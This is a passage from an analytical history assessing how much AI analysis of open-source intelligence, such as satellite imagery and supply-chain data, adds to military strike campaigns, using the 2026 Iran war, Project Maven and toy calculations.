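All of these sources add to what Iran knew before the war, because large bases had operated openly in the region for years. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, thinks American plans underestimated how much targeting intelligence Iran had already gathered on fixed sites.

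### Finding a base, seeing what was there and checking the damage

Iran already knew where the bases and their permanent buildings were, so it did not need AI or new pictures to find them. Those buildings made up most of the Post's count. A year-old picture of a warehouse is as useful as an hour-old one, unless someone has moved the contents.

Images of aircraft and movable radars, however, soon go out of date. The table shows the share of aircraft still in place if a fixed proportion leaves each day.

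| Age of the picture (invented rates) | 10% leave each day | 50% leave each day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 81% | 25% |
| 4 days | 66% | 6% |
| 14 days | 23% | Almost none |

The strongest case that open-source images helped Iran is MizarVision's post about the Saudi base, which was less than two days old when Iran fired and so could have been useful. Before the war, commercial pictures were usually available within hours. Aircraft on the ground also stay in place longer than Iraqi missile launchers did in 1991.

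Even so, the strike that caused the most expensive aircraft loss investigators have described did not require a recent image. In late March, Iran hit an E-3 surveillance plane that crews had repeatedly parked in the same spot, at a base Iran had already attacked. An analyst told the BBC that the Americans had been complacent in not moving aircraft out of range.

AI probably helped less in striking the bases than MizarVision's posts suggest. Iran damaged 26 sites, and a few trained people could look at a new picture of each one every day. Software that counts aircraft saves them time, and MizarVision published its counts for free. AI matters much more when an analyst has to search thousands of pictures, for example to find a ship in open ocean. MizarVision also tracked both carriers, but the damage counts cover sites on land, so they can't show whether the tracking helped anyone.

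Iran also had many occasions to assess damage, since it attacked one air base in Kuwait at least 30 times. Iranian media published sharp satellite pictures of the damage from the start of the war and continued after American companies restricted theirs, so Iran had another source of pictures. AI was probably not essential for assessing damage either, since four Post reporters checked the damage at 15 sites with some outside help.

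### The restrictions on satellite pictures

A few days after the war began, American companies started to withhold pictures of the region. If Iran had relied on those pictures, its strikes on aircraft and other movable targets should have become less effective, while its strikes on buildings should have remained about as effective as before. Economists call such a sudden outside change a natural experiment because it can separate causes that normally occur together.

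CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) gives the dates of most of Planet's changes, and SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that the company later lifted the restrictions.

| 2026 | Planet's pictures of the region |
|---|---|
| Before March 6 | Usually available within hours |
| March 6 | Four-day delay for the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones |
| March 10–11 | Fourteen-day delay, now including Iran and nearby allied bases |
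| April 4 | Indefinite hold on pictures taken since about March 9 |
| By July 5 | Access restored |

Planet said it introduced the delays to keep adversaries from using its pictures against allied troops and civilians. It extended them indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite companies to do so. The government has legal power to order American companies to withhold pictures, but has never formally used it. Vantor also stopped releasing pictures of the Gulf in March, but said it was following its own long-standing policy and had received no explicit request.

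The restrictions may have returned by November. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that describes them as in force across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon.

The natural experiment is hard to interpret, mainly because Iran may never have used the images that the companies withheld. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's imagery. Chinese companies and Russia were under no such restrictions. If Iran relied on their images, its accuracy would have stayed the same after March regardless of how much satellite images mattered.

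Other things changed in the same weeks. Grieco told the BBC that within days Iran had switched from mass salvos to smaller, more precisely aimed ones. American commanders were moving people and aircraft away, both sides were using up missiles, and the ceasefire came four days after the indefinite hold. The Associated Press counted more than 50 successful strikes in the first month, after the initial attacks on radars, and more than 115 in total through August. The slowdown probably reflects the ceasefire much more than any loss of images.

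The restrictions also made the results harder to measure. Where the Post had no sharp picture of its own, it counted a single damaged structure even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several. A fall in recorded damage after March 9 could therefore mean that Iran was hitting less or that outsiders could see less of the damage. The pictures Planet released in July could help resolve this. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reports that Planet released about 250,000 pictures, though the published analysis it describes covered damage inside Iran.

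A proper test would need a record of every weapon Iran fired at a base, with its type, its likely aim point, and whether it was shot down, missed or hit. It would also need American records of where aircraft were parked each day, and evidence of which images Iran had and how old they were. Most of this information is available only to the governments involved.

Suppose the records showed that weapons aimed at aircraft and not shot down hit them 60 percent of the time before the cutoff and 40 percent after, while the rate for buildings fell from 80 to 75 percent. The 5-point fall for buildings would reflect things that affected both kinds of target, such as weaker guidance. Subtracting it from the 20-point fall for aircraft leaves 15 points that the missing pictures might explain. But American crews were also moving aircraft more often, which would also lower the hit rate, so the analyst would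 need the parking records to separate the effect of the movements from that of the missing pictures.

The numbers might also be too small to show a real change. If Iran had aimed 20 such weapons at aircraft in each period, those rates would mean 12 hits before the cutoff and 8 after. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide more than a quarter of the time.

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thinks a two-week delay is enough to keep commercial pictures from being useful for targeting, and doubts that an indefinite hold adds anything. The table of parked aircraft supports his view, unless crews keep using the same spots. The longer hold clearly hurt the public, because commercial pictures had helped reporters show that the United States probably hit the school in Minab and find damage to American bases that the government had not acknowledged.

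## How much could AI analysis of open sources add to a strike campaign?

One way to judge how much AI contributed to the strikes of 2026 is to list what advocates say AI can do and estimate how much each ability could add at each stage of a campaign. Counts of damaged buildings cannot show AI's contribution.

### The claims and who makes them

Some officials say AI finds targets that people would miss. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of the US command responsible for the Middle East, said Maven had helped identify targets for American strikes in Iraq. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, this was the first time the US military had publicly said so about individual strikes.

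Others say AI can map whole supply chains, which is close to what the Tactical School's instructors wanted when they looked for more items like the propeller spring. Brandon Daniels, who runs Exiger, a company that sells supply-chain software, makes this case in JBizNews' *AI exposes hidden risks in US military supply chain tied to China*. Anita Kellogg of the National Defense University, who has no such product to sell, recommends AI mapping of American supply chains, with reservations, in *Operationalizing Economic Statecraft* (2026). Kellogg also wants the Pentagon to study its adversaries' supply chains.

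The most common claim is that AI makes analysis faster. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports that in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Army Technology, the British Army says AI has cut one type of battlefield analysis from 72 hours to one hour. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) go further and argue that the ability to collect data and turn it into working models has become the critical element of military superiority.

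CSIS's *Responding to OSINT* argues that open sources let weaker states and armed groups do things that only major powers could do before. MizarVision says it wants to "democratize and universalize geospatial intelligence", according to Open Source For You's *Chinese Open Source Satellite AI Allegedly Helped Iran Target US Bases*. Small Wars Journal's *Democratized Intelligence* (2025) goes further, claiming that small open-source teams can produce 70 to 90 percent of the value of classified collection at about 2 percent of the cost. It attributes this to RAND studies and congressional testimony but doesn't identify them. It says the ratio is best for tasks such as documenting conflicts and tracing sanctions evasion, but doesn't list judging an enemy's industry among them.

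### Choosing an industry

The best historical argument for AI comes from the mass of German commercial messages that the Allies intercepted in late 1944 and never analyzed. Software could now read them quickly and flag reports that factories had no coal. But those messages were secret, and open sources seldom contain anything like them.

| Question | What open sources often show | What they rarely show |
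|---|---|---|
| Which industry matters? | Trade, company filings, published output | Stocks, spare capacity, how easily users can switch |
| Where are the plants? | Buildings, new construction, transport links | The purpose of a disguised building |
| What did a strike do? | Collapsed roofs, burned buildings | Surviving machines, lost output |
| Did the enemy's forces feel it? | Shortages that civilians report | Military reserves, who gets scarce supplies first |

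The details in the right-hand column decided most of the earlier campaigns. CSIS's *Economic Warfare and Military Power* likewise advises governments to ask whether an adversary can replace an input, and how quickly and cheaply. It also offers the best modern argument that knowledge can be the bottleneck. When the United States and its allies imposed sanctions on Russia, CSIS argues, they had the political will but could not separate military trade from civilian trade precisely enough. That argument is reasonable for sanctions, which governments can apply to thousands of transactions at little cost, but a bombing campaign has to use weapons on every target.

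Even companies often do not know their own supply chains. Kellogg cites surveys in which 60 percent of firms reported a comprehensive view of their direct suppliers, 30 percent said the same of suppliers further down, and only 17 percent analyzed critical suppliers at the fourth level or beyond. AI can fill some of these gaps from public records, but Kellogg quotes Christine Michienzi's warning that such information is usually unverified and accurate only when it is collected. The software also reports supply links that do not exist.

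Stocks are especially hard to estimate from outside because they often change by the small difference between two large flows, so small errors in the flows can produce a large error in the estimated change. Suppose a country makes 100 missiles a month and uses or exports 95, so its stock grows by 120 in two years. An analyst who puts production 5 percent too high and use 5 percent too low will think it grew by 354. With the errors reversed, the analyst will think it shrank. If AI cut each error to 1 percent, the estimate would still range from 73 to 167. That would be an improvement, but few closed countries publish figures anywhere near that accurate.

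Grossman and Goldman explain why AI's progress in other fields may not carry over to warfare. AI became very good at writing code partly because it had a lot of code to learn from and partly because checking whether a program works is fairly easy. They call the lack of good data in warfare a fundamental limitation. Results are also harder to check, since nobody can test a ranking of an enemy's industries until after the bombing, and historians still disagree about the rankings of 1944.

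### Finding targets and hitting them

AI adds little to what a major power already knows about where large factories are, but it could help much more with finding vehicles and ships.

Maven had an early success in 2019, when it picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed on the night American forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi 2026), describes how the ground commander then called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press, a claim the US military rejected. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

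The earliest versions of Maven also detected objects poorly in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, with accuracy below 30 percent and sometimes below 10 percent, according to Manson's book. These early figures are weak evidence of how accurate the software is in 2026.

Open-source analysis helps less with hitting a target once guided weapons exist, though other uses of AI do help. The Washington Institute reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the US Air Force's special operations command, credits AI with cutting the time to send threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Ukraine has put image-recognition software in drones so that they stay on course when jamming cuts off the operator. These systems rely on military sensors and cameras, so they are not evidence that open-source analysis helps hit targets.

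### The most that perfect selection could add

In the toy calculation at the start of this history, perfect knowledge cannot add much if the success rate for choosing and locating targets is already high. The largest possible proportional gain is 1 divided by the current rate, minus 1.

| Success rate of selection now | Gain from perfect selection | Gain if AI closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 6% |
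| 0.7 | 43% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 400% | 200% |

These gains are proportional, so they are the same whether the attacker's weapons hit nine times in ten or one time in ten.

The wars since 1940 fall at different points in the table. The attackers of 2026 had struck Iran's missile industry before and probably started near the top. In 1991 the coalition's list had two of the more than twenty sites in Iraq's nuclear program, a rate of less than 0.1, so a complete list could have multiplied the result more than tenfold. But open sources often help least when a list is this incomplete. Iraq had hidden what most of the missing buildings were for. AI that compared imports, construction and staff movements might have raised suspicions, though nobody can say whether it would have picked out the right buildings.

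### Help at several stages

This bound covers only target selection, and supporters of military AI can fairly object that the software does much more. Ukraine's defense ministry says in *What is the kill chain* that it invests heavily in AI because it needs to improve every step from detecting a target to assessing the result. Small improvements at several stages multiply, as in the second set of invented figures.

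| Toy case (invented figures) | Selection | Hitting | Lasting loss | Military effect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided weapons, no AI | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.126 |
| Perfect selection only | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.180 |
| Modest help at every stage | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.202 |
| Help with selection and hitting only | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.147 |

Modest help from AI at every stage improves the result by 61 percent, more than perfect target selection does. If AI helps only with selecting and hitting targets, the gain is 17 percent. The argument therefore depends on whether AI can make losses last longer and hurt the enemy's forces more.

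Watching repairs is the most plausible way to do it. In the earlier example, a plant needs six weeks to recover and the attacker has enough weapons for one raid every six weeks on average. Evenly spaced raids hold the plant's output at 50 percent, compared with 63 percent for raids at random times, so good timing increases the lost output by a little over a third. In this model, the gain never exceeds about 40 percent at any frequency of raids, which is similar to the gain from perfect selection at a starting rate of 0.7. But an attacker who knows how long repairs take could time raids equally well with a calendar, so watching repairs helps only when repair times are unknown or vary.

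Allied staffs monitored German oil plants in 1944 with photographs and human interpreters. AI could monitor many more plants, more often, with fewer people. It would be no better than the interpreters at judging the condition of machines under collapsed roofs, like those at Schweinfurt.

Errors also compound when AI systems are linked. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries feed several AI systems into one another, each with its own flaws. If four linked systems each independently got one case in ten wrong, only about 66 percent of cases would be handled correctly throughout.

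### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

There is little direct evidence of results. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a comparison of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven reached a base there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
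|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the 54 additional civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, but that difference could easily be chance.

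The comparison also cannot separate Maven's effect from that of other changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 may not have involved it. The Intercept acknowledges these limits.

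The study weakens the claim that AI made strikes more careful. Airwars found no evidence that the software reduced harm, even though its developers had first trained it on drone footage from Somalia. The figures do not show whether the strikes weakened the armed group al-Shabaab, and the targets were mostly people rather than factories.

Better studies may be impossible with the records that exist. *‘We want to use it for everything’*, an Independent article reposted by Newswav, reports that the United States may not be recording when it uses AI in individual airstrikes. Without such records, even the Pentagon could not compare strikes with and without AI.

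Controlled tests of analysts using AI have been small. In one experiment, people working on realistic military intelligence tasks under time pressure did better with AI tools that searched and summarized text and picked out names. Their estimates of probability came closer to those of experts than the control group's did. The researchers warned that AI had limits when information was ambiguous or contradictory, as most evidence about an enemy's economy is.

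### More targets or better ones

Through the Scarlet Dragon exercise, the US Army came to aim for 1,000 decisions an hour, equivalent to 24,000 a day. American forces hit around 500 targets a day in the opening weeks of the war in Iran, according to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. That was about 2 percent of the goal.

The exercise's comparison with the 2003 invasion overstates the software's advantage, because the 2003 staff were fighting a war with the databases and weapons of the time, while the 20 soldiers were in an exercise. Faster processing is also not new. Grossman and Goldman describe a system that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, deployed in Iraq in 2007, which cut the time to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or minutes.

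Finding more targets does not mean finding better ones, and ranking targets can be worth more than adding to the list. The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting Is Already Here* relays reports that the Israeli military went from identifying 10 targets in ten days to identifying 100. Suppose that 10 plants make half of an industry's output and another 90 make the rest. Attacking all 100 instead of the top 10 would take ten times as many weapons but only double the lost output.

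A long target list is valuable against an enemy that disperses. North Vietnam saved its fuel in 1966 by spreading it over hundreds of hidden sites, and no staff then could have kept track of them all. AI might now be able to, which would make dispersal a weaker defense. The attacker would then need hundreds of cheap, accurate weapons, and Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that Western militaries in particular buy too few of those. Russia's Lancet attack drones cost $30,000 to $35,000 each, while many Western systems cost millions.

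Sometimes approval rules, rather than a shortage of targets or weapons, limit the pace of strikes. The retired general David Deptula recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that early in the war in Afghanistan, a four-star general had to approve every bomb. He says the rules once led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Faster checks might have made commanders more willing to approve strikes, but only if the checks were good. A fast system that relies on old records repeats their errors, as probably happened at Minab.

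### The defender has better data

Defenders can use the same tools on their own economies. In July 2026 Trump ordered rules requiring military contractors to trace every part, piece of equipment and program in their products back to the raw materials. DefenseScoop's *Trump authorizes use of AI for defense supply chain mapping* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may use AI to find bottlenecks and single points of failure in the results.

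A government can require firms to report such links and punish those that lie, while an outsider has to guess. It can also ask about stocks and spare machines, information that Allied analysts lacked in 1943. If it then builds reserves or qualifies second suppliers, even a perfect target list becomes less useful to an attacker. In the last row of the toy table, AI helped the attacker with selection and hitting and raised the result from 0.126 to 0.147. If the defender's preparations cut the rate of lasting loss from 0.4 to 0.3, the result falls to 0.110, which is below the 0.126 without AI.

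This advantage depends on follow-through, and companies often resist sharing what they know. Trump gave the Pentagon 180 days to write the rules. A complete map of weak points would also be valuable to foreign spies.

Defenders can also feed false information to an attacker's software. Small Wars Journal notes that people deliberately manipulate open sources, and Grossman and Goldman warn that an adversary can attack every step in building and using a model. Serbian troops fooled NATO pilots with decoys in 1999. An AI that automatically collects public data gives defenders more places to plant false information. *Obstructive Warfare*, a 2024 forecast, predicted that armies would respond to better sensing by digging in and fighting in cities, which would lead to longer wars and munitions shortages.

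### Who would gain most

The United States spent $101.1 billion on intelligence in the 2025 fiscal year. Open sources duplicate much of what that money buys, so AI analysis of them mainly saves a major power time and labor. An actor that collects little intelligence of its own starts lower in the selection table and can gain proportionally far more.

A weak force may still gain little in absolute terms. If it chooses well one time in five and hits one time in twenty, with the same rates as before for lasting loss and military effect, 2 of every 1,000 tons it uses have a military effect. Perfect selection raises that to 10. For the major power in the toy table, perfect selection raises the figure from 126 to 180. The weak force gets five times the result and the major power only 1.4 times, but the major power gains 54 effective tons per 1,000, compared with 8 for the weak force.

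Recent wars fit this pattern fairly well. Yemen's Houthi movement, which has no satellites, used a public ship-tracking system to help it attack roughly 50 vessels in the Red Sea between November 2023 and June 2024. The open data let the Houthis find ships they could not otherwise have followed, but they sank only two and seized one. Even so, many shipping companies sent their ships around Africa, so a few hits can matter when ships can take another route.

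According to CSIS, Ukraine bought access to a Finnish company's radar satellites and located more than 7,000 Russian military positions within months. The satellite data helped it destroy hundreds of Russian assets. This is the best evidence that commercial data can greatly expand what a smaller country knows, and it also suggests that Ukraine could find far more targets than it could hit.

Actors with accurate weapons but poor intelligence have the most to gain from AI analysis of open sources. However, they may lose access to those sources when they need them. Commercial satellite companies restricted access to their images during the Iran war, and Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026) points out that American law already allows orders limiting what licensed satellites can do.

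AI that reads open sources would help an attacker more against an open economy than against a closed one. Kellogg observes that foreign rivals can map American industry with relative ease because so much American financial and corporate data is public, while the United States has trouble getting comparable data on China. But open economies also tend to trade with more partners, which gives them more ways to replace what they lose.
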